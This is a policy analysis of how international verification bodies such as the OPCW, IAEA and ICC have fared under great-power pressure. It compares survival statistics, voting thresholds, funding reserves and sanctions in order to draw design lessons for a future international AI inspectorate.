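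The uncertainty matters because President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He had taken no active steps to do so by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could reduce such suspicions by bringing radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The three countries could agree to this before the treaty enters into force. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association was still urging them to begin technical talks.

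## How the cases compare and what statistics on withdrawals show

The UN Security Council created four of the seven verification bodies in the table below, and all four have closed. Governments set up the other three under treaties, and all three still exist.

| Dispute | Who was displeased | Pressure | What decided the outcome | Existence | Work | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2002 | United States | Head, threats to dues | Two-thirds of those voting could remove the head, and abstentions did not count | Kept | Recovered quickly | Mostly kept, but not tested against Washington |
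| UNSCOM, 1998–1999 | Iraq, Russia | Access, reputation | Governments could lend staff and run joint intelligence operations | Lost | Lost | Badly damaged |
| UNMOVIC, 2003 | United States | Reputation, then invasion | No rule could stop an invasion | Lost in 2007 | Lost | Later evidence supported its findings |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2017 | Russia | Mandate | The mandate had an end date, so one veto was enough | Lost | Moved to the OPCW | Kept with most Council members |
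| OPCW since 2018 | Russia | Budget votes, hacking, reputation | Russia had no veto | Kept | Kept | Kept with most voting members, disputed over Douma |
| IAEA, 1982–1983 | United States | Dues, participation | Washington needed the inspections | Kept | Kept | Not at issue |
| IAEA, 2004–2005 | United States | Head | Washington could not find 12 Board members to block reappointment | Kept | Kept | Kept |
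| IAEA in Iran since 2025 | Iran, after Israeli and American attacks | Access, threats | No inspectorate can force its way in | Kept | Lost at the bombed sites | Disputed by Iran |
| North Korea panel, 2024 | Russia | Mandate | The mandate needed yearly renewal, so one veto was enough | Lost | Partly replaced by eleven governments | Replacement has less authority |
| CTBTO since 1999 | United States, Russia | Dues, ratification | The treaty needs 44 named states, but the commission needs no renewal | Kept | Sensors work, inspections cannot start | Mostly kept, with one accusation unresolved |

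An inspectorate's legal basis explains its survival better than the amount of pressure it faces does. Russia ended two of the Security Council's bodies with a veto, but the United States could not have dissolved the OPCW or the IAEA on its own, however hard it pressed them.

In three of the disputes, inspectorates lost access to a country around the time of an American military attack: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Better voting rules would not have prevented these losses of access. A similar attack on data centres in the United States or China is much less likely because both countries have nuclear weapons. The greater risk there is that the government simply refuses access.

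Some of the cases are surprising. UNMOVIC had the best protection against government influence but had less than four months to inspect. Closeness to the United States hurt UNSCOM's credibility more than years of Russian hostility hurt the OPCW's.

No great power left any of these bodies for good. The United States came closest in 1982, when it stayed away from the IAEA for about five months. But it has left many other organisations and treaties, and political scientists have studied what happened to them.

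### American withdrawals since 1945

Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, a political scientist at LMU Munich, examined 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States stopped supporting an international institution (*After Exit*, 2021). He counted a withdrawal if the United States gave up its membership, stopped all its payments or failed to ratify an agreement it had signed. His examples include the IAEA in 1982 and the test ban treaty in 1999.

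He compared each institution in the ten years before the American withdrawal and the ten years after. He looked at how many states took part, whether the remaining members followed the rules and paid their dues, and whether regular meetings continued. He called an institution "resilient" if none of these got worse. Of the 115 institutions, 75 (65 percent) were resilient. Organisations did better than agreements, with 40 of 50 resilient (80 percent) against 36 of 65 (55 percent). These subtotals add up to 76, as do his subtotals for the Cold War and the years after it. The total of 75 is probably off by one, which makes no practical difference.

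Heinkelmann-Wild then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. He scored institutions on an index of their powers, which covered precise and binding rules, an independent secretariat with a large staff, monitoring, dispute settlement and enforcement. A one-unit rise raised an institution's chance of holding up by about 38 percentage points. The chance fell by about 29 points if the institution still depended on the United States to address the problem it dealt with, or if the United States tried to sabotage it after leaving. Each additional strong and independent member raised the chance by about 2.5 points.

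The 38-point result for institutional powers is less solid than it looks. When he replaced the index with a single measure, such as a large staff or precise rules, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so a designer cannot tell from his results which of the powers matters most.

Heinkelmann-Wild described the 2021 paper as work in progress, and his newer results are much gloomier.

| Source | Cases | Held up | Declined | Failed |
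|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2021 | 115 | 65% | 35% | Not counted separately |
| Prize essay on his 2024 dissertation | 110 | 29% | 56% | 14% |
| Peer-reviewed article, 2025 | 130 | 35% | 52% | 13% |

The essay is *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (2025). The article is *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*, which covers withdrawals up to 2024. Only 29 of the article's 130 cases are organisations. The rest are agreements, which had also done worse in 2021. But this mix explains little of the change, because about 61 percent of the cases would still have held up if organisations and agreements had each matched their 2021 rates.

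Most of the drop must therefore come from new cases or new measurements. The article looks at the share of dues that members paid and the share of signatories that ratified within four years. The 2021 paper looked for budget crises and open rejection of the rules, which are easier to avoid than a small fall in payments. The two sets of results are compatible if many institutions continue but work less well after the United States leaves. In the article's data, 87 percent of institutions avoided outright failure, but only 35 percent kept as much support from their other members as before.

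Whether an institution survives a great power's displeasure seems to depend in large part on what its other members do. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement, the European Union defended it and worked with China to keep it going. The UN Population Fund's secretariat persuaded other governments to pay more. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees tried to do the same, but it had a poor reputation, and some governments cut their contributions as well.

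Two of the failures are especially relevant because both agreements involved checking on rivals. The Open Skies Treaty let NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Russia left after the United States did, which defeated the treaty's purpose. European governments wanted to keep the Iran nuclear deal alive but could not protect Iran from American financial sanctions. Other countries can replace American money fairly easily, but not American participation in an agreement that exists to restrain the United States and its rivals.

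### Voting rules and the decision to leave

Heinkelmann-Wild also asked which organisations the United States was most likely to leave. It left 19 of the 78 that decide by majority vote (24 percent), 4 of the 27 with weighted votes (15 percent) and 3 of the 24 that require unanimity (13 percent). He argues that a powerful state stays if it can block decisions it dislikes. With so few withdrawals, the gap could be due to chance, but his study of Donald Trump's first term also supports this argument. *(De-)Coding “America First”* (2025) covers 41 attacks on 24 institutions and finds that Trump escalated them where the United States had little influence.

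He suggests giving veto rights to all the powers that matter for a given problem, so that they have less reason to leave. This could be a bad bargain for an inspectorate, because a state with a veto could remain a member and block any finding against itself. The United States did serious damage from inside the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals court until the court stopped working. According to Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2022), in *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations*, the WTO's officials did little to save the court because they lacked strong leadership and a suitable internal structure. The European Union later organised a substitute court with other trading powers.

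### Which organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the international organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Organisations with many and varied members lasted longer. In later work, summarised by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, she adds that young organisations, small ones and those with broad mandates are more likely to die.

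Other studies also find that size matters. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) classed an organisation as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a large staff. About 10 percent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, by Debre and Dijkstra, reports that in their earlier research on 150 organisations, only four with large bureaucracies had been dissolved, all after major shocks such as the Second World War. Their threshold for a large staff was only 50 people. They think that experienced officials help an organisation adapt and fight for its survival, and that governments hesitate to throw away such expertise.

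However, a large staff does not guarantee that an organisation will survive. The League of Nations was a major organisation, but its members decided that starting again with the United Nations was worth it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments may give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep.

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) estimated how much a withdrawal changed an organisation's risk of death in the following year. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counted as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if it merged into another or had a direct successor.

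Withdrawals in general made no clear difference to an organisation's risk of death, and neither did the number of states that left at once. But the estimate for founding members implies that the exit of one multiplied the risk by about five, although the margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 20. Only about 0.7 percent of organisations died in an average year, and the data contain 74 withdrawals by founders, so a fivefold risk would amount to two or three deaths. Some of these exits may also have been symptoms of decline. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council shortly before it collapsed, but falling demand for tin had already undermined it.

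Surprisingly, organisations seemed safer after one of their largest economies left. Only five of the 51 organisations that lost such a member died. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six. The paper suggests that such a departure can push the remaining members to reform or unite. The UN Industrial Development Organization, for example, lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms.

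The statistical evidence for this benefit is weak. The estimated effect is so large that it almost certainly means no organisation died in the year after such an exit. But with about 100 of these exits and a normal death rate of 0.7 percent, one would expect fewer than one death anyway. It is safer to conclude only that organisations often survive the loss of a large economy.

The exceptions include several bodies that managed trade in a single commodity. Australia, which produced about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money and influence over the market. Its remaining members could not do its job without such a large producer, and it eventually dissolved.

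When a major organisation closes, its work often continues elsewhere. Of the 26 defunct major organisations studied in *Governance abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024), 21 passed legal arrangements or assets to a successor. UNSCOM and the Joint Investigative Mechanism also had successors, but a successor may have weaker rights, as the North Korea panel's does.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

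On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. Romero and Patrick (2026) note in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* that many were small and specialised, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The list also included the UN's climate convention, its scientific panel on climate change and UN Women. By comparison, Heinkelmann-Wild counted 166 American withdrawals from organisations and agreements in the 80 years to 2024.

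Devex suggested in *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* that the order was perhaps as much about appearances as about a real break. The United States stayed in the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the IAEA and the CTBTO, but the administration was still reviewing its other memberships in June.

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) that same month. Facing the loss of a major donor, the WHO planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. China promised it another $500 million over five years and was set to become its largest state donor. That may be a reasonable rescue for a health agency, but an AI inspectorate that relied on Chinese money after the United States left would find it much harder to persuade Washington that its findings were impartial.

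The administration also pressured organisations it did not leave. By spring 2026 the United States owed the United Nations about $4 billion, and it planned to keep withholding dues until the UN accepted nine reforms. The UN cut its regular budget by 15 percent and eliminated nearly 3,000 headquarters posts. In October 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and higher port fees against countries that supported a plan to limit shipping emissions. An inspectorate that gives no country a veto would also be vulnerable to such threats, because a great power without enough votes to get its way can threaten other governments to change theirs.

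Dijkstra (2026), in *Second Attempt at America First*, calls the second Trump administration an existential challenge to many organisations. He says it has moved faster and more broadly than the first, and has weakened the American agencies whose expertise international organisations use. Losing this expertise could seriously harm inspectorates, since American laboratories did much of the early research on nuclear safeguards. He still expects more organisations to shrink or merge than to collapse.

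Other governments may be less able to help than before. Heinkelmann-Wild said in LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what’s sustaining them* (2025) that Europe had done less to fill the gaps than in Trump's first term, partly because it was spending more on defence and feared provoking Washington. Success rates from earlier decades may therefore be too optimistic. Preparation can help, though. UNESCO once received over 20 percent of its budget from the United States but had reduced that share to about 8 percent by the time the Americans left again.

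### What the odds mean for an AI body

An AI inspectorate would start with several features that these studies link to failure. It would be young, and it might be small. If the United States and China founded it and one of them left, it would lose a member that was both a founder and a large economy. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found opposite effects for founders and for large economies, so their averages do not give a clear prediction.

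The bauxite case and Open Skies are more useful comparisons. The United States and China have much of what an AI inspectorate would need to check, including chips and large data centres. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep accepting limits on its own AI development. European countries could pay the inspectors, but they could not restore the bargain between the two powers. The inspectorate might keep its offices and regular meetings but have nothing important left to inspect.

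Strong institutional powers might make up for some of this dependence. In Heinkelmann-Wild's full model, a one-unit rise on the index of powers multiplies an institution's odds of holding up by about 16, while dependence on the United States divides them by about 8. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a well-designed institution could more than overcome its dependence, but both are so imprecise that the combined effect could be negative. The model also covers only American withdrawals, so it can't show how an institution would fare if China left.

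The studies count organisations' members, payments, meetings or deaths, and none measures whether governments believed an organisation's findings. By those counts, the IAEA could look healthy in 2026 even though it could not account for Iran's enriched uranium, and UNMOVIC would count as a failure even though later searches supported what it had reported about Iraq. The studies also miss much of the pressure on inspectorates. Heinkelmann-Wild counts a cut in funding only if it is complete, which leaves out threats and late payments.

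States also choose which organisations to leave, which could distort the results. They may quit the ones that matter least to them or the ones they cannot control. If great powers mostly leave organisations that can manage without them, the survival rates will overstate the chances of an AI inspectorate that needs them. Heinkelmann-Wild planned to test for this kind of bias but had not yet done so in the 2021 paper.

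There are too few inspectorates to estimate a separate death rate for them. The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO have existed for about 128 years combined. At the average death rate of 0.7 percent a year, there would be roughly a 40 percent chance of all three surviving that long. Their record is therefore too short to show that treaty inspectorates are more likely to survive than other organisations.

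## Rules that protect the head, the votes and the money

Individual disputes can help a designer choose rules in a way that survival statistics cannot, because the statistics group together organisations with very different founding texts. Bustani lost his job at the OPCW under one voting rule and would have kept it under several others. Disputes over reappointments, mandates and unpaid dues can be tested against different rules in the same way. Each protection also has a drawback, usually that governments find it harder to correct an inspectorate that is doing its job badly.

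### A single term

A head who hopes for a second term needs votes from the governments he or she inspects. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, avoids this by electing its chief prosecutor for a single nine-year term. The ICC is not an inspectorate, but its prosecutor investigates powerful people, and both the United States and Russia have imposed sanctions on its officials.

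A single nine-year term would have spared the IAEA its 2005 fight over Mohamed ElBaradei, because Washington would have had no reappointment to oppose. But ElBaradei, who took office in December 1997, would have had to leave at the end of 2006, about three years before he did, and his predecessor, Hans Blix, would have had to leave in 1990 instead of 1997. Nine years is also a long time to keep a poor leader. Six or seven might be a better compromise.

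This rule does not protect a head from dismissal mid-term. Bustani was already in his last permitted term when he was dismissed in 2002.

### Removal for misconduct

The OPCW's members could dismiss Bustani for "lack of confidence" because their treaty listed no grounds for removal. A better treaty would list the grounds and require a hearing before independent judges. The ILO tribunal later said Bustani should have had such a hearing.

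Before the vote, Douglas Scott, president of a Canadian disarmament group, gave delegates a possible list of grounds for dismissal, which Disarmament Diplomacy printed. He thought a director-general could properly lose the post for corruption, for disregarding the directions of the conference or the Council, or for exceeding his legal powers. Scott found no such charge among the 30 or so American complaints, and he traced about a quarter of them to the OPCW's lack of money. He openly supported Bustani, and judges might have taken a harsher view of, for example, Bustani's private offer to give his deputy's post to an American. But under such a list, the United States would have had to prove a specific charge.

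In July 2026, the ICC's members removed a chief prosecutor for the first time. A female subordinate had accused the prosecutor, Karim Khan of Britain, of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The court's internal watchdog closed the matter in 2024 because she had not filed a formal complaint, according to Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court who criticises how it handled the case. The president of the members' assembly then asked the UN's internal investigators to take over. They gathered more than 5,000 pages, which three judges from South Africa, Belgium and Jamaica spent nearly three months reviewing.

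Mwende reports in *Process on trial* (2026) that the judges unanimously concluded in March 2026 that the investigators' findings did not establish misconduct. The assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 member governments, disagreed and suspended Khan in June. On 24 July, 82 of the 125 members voted that he had committed serious misconduct and removed him, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026).

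Laucci argues that the court's rules gave the Bureau no power to continue once the judges had found no misconduct. The International Federation for Human Rights and several partner groups replied that the judges' opinion had always been advisory. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, thought the judges had nothing to rule on because the investigators had failed to make proper findings. According to Irish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges’ advice in Karim Khan misconduct case*, the judges said they faced two entirely conflicting accounts and could not determine whether the complainant was credible. Their opinion therefore did not show that the complaint was false.

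The investigators and the judges were working to different standards of proof, which was part of the trouble. Laucci explains that UN investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct took place, while the ILO tribunal, which hears the ICC's staff disputes, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges also had only a written file. James Eadie, a barrister Khan's lawyers had hired, had recommended that the investigators only collect evidence and that judges then hear the witnesses and decide the facts. Khan's side had an obvious interest in this procedure, but it is also how courts normally settle a dispute that depends on whom to believe.

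The ICC's members also changed the rules during the case. They created the panel of judges in December 2025, more than a year after the allegations became public. In *Removing the ICC Prosecutor*, Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026) expected two votes, with two-thirds of those voting needed to find serious misconduct and then more than half of all members needed to remove the prosecutor. Middle East Eye, a news site, reported that the Bureau had merged these into one vote. ABILA (2026), the American branch of the International Law Association, noted that the criteria for choosing the judges were secret.

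None of this proves that the United States brought about Khan's removal. It had no vote because it is not a member of the court, and the complaint came from Khan's own office. But it had imposed sanctions on him over his pursuit of Israeli leaders, and the improvised procedure made it easier for his supporters to allege a political motive. The sanctions also kept him from defending himself in person, because the assembly met in New York.

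An AI inspectorate's treaty could avoid much of this by settling the procedure before anyone is accused. It could provide a standing list of judges, with three drawn by lot for each case, and a hearing in a country that has promised to admit the accused. It should also state whether a finding of no misconduct is final. A final finding could keep a head in office after most members have lost faith in him or her, as it would have kept Khan. But if members can overrule the finding, the hearing protects the head only when they choose to respect the result.

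A good hearing before the vote protects the head better than a later appeal. Khan said he would go to the ILO tribunal if the vote went against him. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that the tribunal can review such a political decision, although it reviewed Bustani's dismissal. They add that reinstating Khan might not be feasible by the time the tribunal ruled.

### A deputy to take over

A great power has less to gain from removing an institution's head if the work continues without interruption. The ICC's two deputy prosecutors had run the office since Khan went on leave in May 2025, so it did not stop when he lost his job. The arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister also stayed in force, because only the court's judges can withdraw them, according to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026).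 An inspectorate's treaty could likewise provide that inspections under way and published findings remain valid when the head leaves.

Automatic succession would not have saved UNSCOM in 1999. When Richard Butler left, his American deputy took charge, but by then Russia and Iraq did not trust an American to run the inspections. Succession works only if the members also trust the deputy, so they should elect both officials together, from different political groups.

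A known successor can also make removal more tempting. When Bustani was removed in 2002, his job passed temporarily to John Gee, the deputy he had been trying to get rid of. A treaty could reduce the temptation by barring the deputy from becoming the permanent head.

### Incompetence, bias and secret sites

Governments have good reasons for wanting some control over the head. An AI inspectorate would send people into data centres that hold military plans and trade secrets. Its head might be incompetent, favour one side, or choose sites to punish critics, as the United States accused Bustani of doing. Supporters of a protected term reply that independent judges can deal with such a head.

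That answer works well for corruption and abuse of power. Judges could examine how a head chose sites and decide whether the aim was to punish someone. It works less well for bias, since a head can favour one side through many small decisions without breaking any rule.

A grave misconduct standard works worst for incompetence. Most of the complaints against Bustani were about matters such as running out of money and upsetting the staff, which are not grave misconduct. The treaty could also allow removal for persistent failure to correct serious faults reported by an outside auditor. Under that rule, Bustani might have lost his job lawfully, because his secretariat had not fully acted on the auditor's advice about budgets. He would also have had a chance to show how much of the shortage was the fault of governments that paid late or forced the estimates down.

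Judges are slow too. Almost two years passed between the first allegations against Khan and the vote. Suspension can protect an organisation during that time, but if a committee of governments can suspend the head on its own, a great power has less need to win the final vote. It would be safer to have the judges decide on suspension within a few weeks.

A disciplinary hearing cannot recover a leaked secret. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with the companies. Governments with advanced AI companies could then keep foreign inspectors away from much of the sensitive technology. The proposal covers only civilian AI, and it depends on national regulators being honest, which is a serious weakness if the government that employs them is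 the suspected cheat.

The judges therefore answer only part of the objection. Governments would still need outside audits, control over the budget and strict limits on what inspectors may see and take away. These measures would give them some influence over the organisation without letting them dismiss its head for an unwelcome finding.

### A treaty and a permanent mandate

Unlike the panel on North Korea, an inspectorate with its own treaty, such as the IAEA or the OPCW, does not need the Security Council's permission to continue. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to two writers at the institute of the AI company Anthropic, recommends copying the IAEA for this reason.

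A treaty binds only the states that join it, and North Korea would never have joined one that created a panel to investigate its own smuggling. Treaties are also slow. The letter estimates that states have needed about a decade to build an institution they trust enough to submit to. It suggests setting up the organisation first and making its first task developing verification methods. The treaty should also avoid a ratification rule like that of the test ban treaty, which lets a single country stop the treaty from taking effect.

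A permanent mandate can become useless if the technology changes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a capable model. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would therefore catch fewer and fewer of the dangerous models. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. The authority to inspect could then be permanent while the limits changed.

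But if every revision needed a new agreement, a state could weaken the inspectorate by blocking updates. The treaty could instead let the experts' new limit take effect unless a large majority of members rejected it. Trager and colleagues apply the same principle to enforcement. Each country's laws would automatically restrict trade with countries that had lost their certification, so governments would have to act together to stop enforcement rather than to start it.

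### The 2002 vote counted again

In April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The other 47 of the OPCW's 145 members did not take part. The result depended on whether the voting rule counted the countries that abstained or did not take part.

| Rule for removing the head | Yes votes needed | Result with 48 yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the yes and no votes (the rule used) | 37 of 55 | Passed with 11 to spare |
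| More than half of those taking part, including abstainers | 50 of 98 | Failed by 2 |
| Two-thirds of those taking part, including abstainers | 66 of 98 | Failed by 18 |
| More than half of all members (the ICC's rule) | 73 of 145 | Failed by 25 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Failed by 49 |

The last rule would have been almost impossible to satisfy. Even if all 43 abstainers had voted yes, the total would have been 91, six short of the 97 needed. The United States would also have had to bring in countries that had stayed away or had lost their votes because of unpaid dues.

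The recount assumes that governments would have voted the same way under every rule. Some abstainers may have known that the motion would pass without them, and Washington would have pressed them harder under a stricter rule. Washington could plausibly have found two more votes, but 25 would have been much more difficult.

The members did not agree beforehand on how many votes removal required. Less than two weeks before the vote, Bustani's assistant said it would take two-thirds of the whole membership, while other reports put it at two-thirds of those present and voting. A removal clause should state the number of votes needed as well as the grounds.

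A very high threshold can also protect a head who should be removed. The ICC's rule required 63 votes, and 82 members voted against Khan. A rule requiring two-thirds of all 125 members would have set the threshold at 84, and he would have kept his job even though almost two-thirds of the members had concluded that he was guilty of serious misconduct. At the start of the session, Sierra Leone proposed making removal harder, but the other members refused.

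The ICC's majority of all members, combined with a binding finding by judges, therefore looks better than the two-thirds rule. It would have saved Bustani, and it does not let countries decide almost every case by staying away.

Closing the inspectorate or cancelling one of its tasks could reasonably require the votes of two-thirds of all members, because neither is likely to be urgent. The same threshold would be a mistake for adding tasks, because the OPCW gained the power to name the users of chemical weapons in Syria only because abstentions did not count. But if new powers are easy to add and hard to remove, cautious governments may refuse to join.

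### The UN's cash shortage

Voting rules do not help an inspectorate that cannot pay its staff. The UN's recent troubles show how an organization can run short of money even when nobody votes to cut off its funding. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 percent less than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a 15 percent cut.

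The UN was still running out of cash after it cut its budget. At the start of July its finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said it had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Only 119 of the 193 members had paid. China still owed about $430 million of its $635 million for the year. The United States owed $767 million for 2026 and about $2 billion from earlier years. The budget cut had saved roughly $260 million, about a third of one year's American dues.

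Ramanathan planned to keep September's meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around" and delaying other payments. That month the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, but still owed more than $4 billion in total. By October, unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and one country owed over 90 percent of them, an Indian diplomat complained in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

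The American payment almost equalled a full year's dues, but it came nine months into the year, and until then the UN could not safely plan on having it. Delays like this can force an inspectorate to cancel visits, as they did at the OPCW in 2001. A state can cause such delays without being hostile. China, for example, was not trying to punish the UN when it paid late.

The UN's own accounting made matters worse. Until June 2026, it had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it, a rule that Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) calls "Kafkaesque". Suppose an organisation has a budget of 100 million, receives only 80 million and spends all of that. The rule treats the missing 20 million as a saving and deducts it from the members' next bills. The organisation then asks for only 80 million towards another budget of 100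 million, so it is 20 million short even if everyone pays on time. An AI inspectorate should never adopt this rule, and it should be allowed to keep late payments and spend them the following year.

### How long a reserve would last

A reserve gives an inspectorate time to negotiate, find other money or cut costs in an orderly way. Suppose its yearly budget is 100 million dollars and its reserve is 50 million. If a member that pays 22 percent of the budget, the American share of the UN's regular budget, stops paying, the reserve covers the gap for about 27 months. If a member that pays 20 percent, the Chinese share, stops at the same time, the gap is 42 million a year and the reserve lasts about 14 months.

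Limiting any one member's share to 10 percent would make the reserve last much longer. So would a modest cut in spending.

| Members that stop paying | Yearly gap | Reserve lasts | Reserve lasts if spending falls by 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that pays 22 percent | 22 million | 27 months | 50 months |
| Two that pay 22 and 20 percent | 42 million | 14 months | 19 months |
| One that pays 10 percent | 10 million | 60 months | No gap left |
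| Two that pay 10 percent each | 20 million | 30 months | 60 months |

The example leaves out inflation and assumes that the other members pay on time. Even so, a reserve of this size would easily have covered the American suspension of payments to the IAEA in 1982, which lasted about five months. It would not have covered the debt from earlier years that the United States owes to the UN's regular budget, which equals more than two and a half years of dues. To get through a four-year American presidency without American money and without cutting spending, the inspectorate would need 88 million dollars. If China also refused to pay, it would need 168 million.

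Members would have to pay for the reserve on top of their dues, and finance ministries dislike leaving money idle. A large reserve could also make late payment seem harmless. The treaty should therefore let the inspectorate use the reserve only to replace unpaid dues, and require the late payer to refill it.

A low ceiling on each member's share of the budget raises the bill for the other members. The UN caps shares at 22 percent. If the United States and China paid 10 percent each instead of 22 and 20, the other members' combined bill would rise from 58 million to 80 million, or by 38 percent. A low ceiling might still be worth it, since UNESCO was better prepared for the latest American departure after reducing the American share of its budget.

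### Penalties and longer budgets

The threat of losing their vote over unpaid dues works on some countries. Several OPCW members reportedly paid their debts just in time to vote on Bustani's future. The threat did not work on the United States at the test-ban organisation in 2007. Suspending the vote after one year of arrears instead of two would be fairer to members that pay, but it would probably still matter little to a great power that can get its way by other means.

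An AI inspectorate might be able to withhold something more valuable. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a country without certification could lose access to specialised chips and to other members' markets for AI products. If certification depended on paying dues, falling behind could cost a country far more than its contribution. But the other members might hesitate to punish the United States or China this way, because their own companies would lose suppliers and customers.

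Budgets that cover several years give opponents fewer chances to block them. The OPCW still had yearly budgets in October 2018, when its Council failed by one vote to approve the money for investigations in Syria. It now uses two-year budgets. A treaty could also keep the old budget in force, adjusted for inflation, until members agreed on a new one. But an inspectorate might then have to wait years for money to check a new kind of chip. Longer budgets also don't make members pay on time.

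### Endowments and levies

An endowment would free an inspectorate from relying on yearly dues, but at a withdrawal rate of 4 percent a year, it would take 2.5 billion dollars to fund an annual budget of 100 million. *An IAEA for AI* proposes that Anthropic give about one billion dollars to start the agency. That would pay for 40 percent of the budget at the same withdrawal rate, or all of it for ten years if the inspectorate spent the capital.

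The letter recognises that a company should not control the organisation that checks its work. It proposes holding the gift in escrow, with a third party keeping the money until a set number of other contributors join. It also suggests that companies should have to contribute before being recognised as legitimate developers of advanced AI. One donor could still dominate, despite the letter's claim that this would be impossible, because one contributor out of a hundred could provide most of the money. The rule would also need a ceiling on each contributor's share.

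The United States could freeze an endowment held in American banks, so the inspectorate would have to spread the money across several countries and currencies.

A levy on chips or data centres would produce a regular income without a large initial gift. Some international organisations already raise money from the activity they deal with. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from fees for patents and trademarks, and the funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. UNMOVIC received a share of Iraqi oil revenue, an arrangement that would be harder to repeat.

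Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global register of AI chips and records of who holds each one. They do not propose a levy, but the same records could be used to bill chip holders. If the register listed ten million chips, a yearly fee of ten dollars each would raise 100 million dollars, a tiny sum compared with the price of the hardware.

A fee on registered chips would give owners one more reason to hide them, although a weak one at ten dollars a chip. A more awkward problem is that the inspectorate would earn more when companies bought more chips, even if its job was to enforce a limit on them. Members could avoid this by fixing the inspectorate's total income and setting the fee each year by dividing that total by the number of registered chips.

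Collecting the levy as a single fee at the factory would be simpler than billing every data centre, because so few plants make the most advanced chips. But a government could order the companies on its territory not to pay, just as it can withhold its own dues. The inspectorate would be less exposed if it combined the levy with assessed contributions and a reserve, because a hostile state would have to block both sources of income and wait for the reserve to run out.

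## Protecting staff and keeping evidence flowing

A reserve cannot pay an inspectorate's staff if no bank will move the money. The International Criminal Court (ICC) shows how this can happen. The United States sanctioned two of its officials in 2020, lifted those sanctions the next year, began listing officials again in 2025, and extended the sanctions to the whole court in October 2026. A body that monitors AI would probably depend on American banks, software companies and cloud providers, as the ICC does. It might also lose access to data centres, as the IAEA lost access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Some monitoring could continue without inspectors, but engineers have yet to build much of the equipment.

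### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

President Donald Trump signed the order authorizing the current sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned 13 people, including half of the court's 18 judges, according to the Washington Examiner's *ICC condemns Rubio’s sanctions targeting court president and prosecutor*.

| Date | Whom the United States listed |
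|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou, and both deputy prosecutors, Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang |
| December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer |
| October 2026 | The court itself |

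The names come from Global Issues' *International Criminal Court* (2025), RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026) and OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. Seye was also a candidate in the court's next election of judges, so sanctioning him could discourage others from standing.

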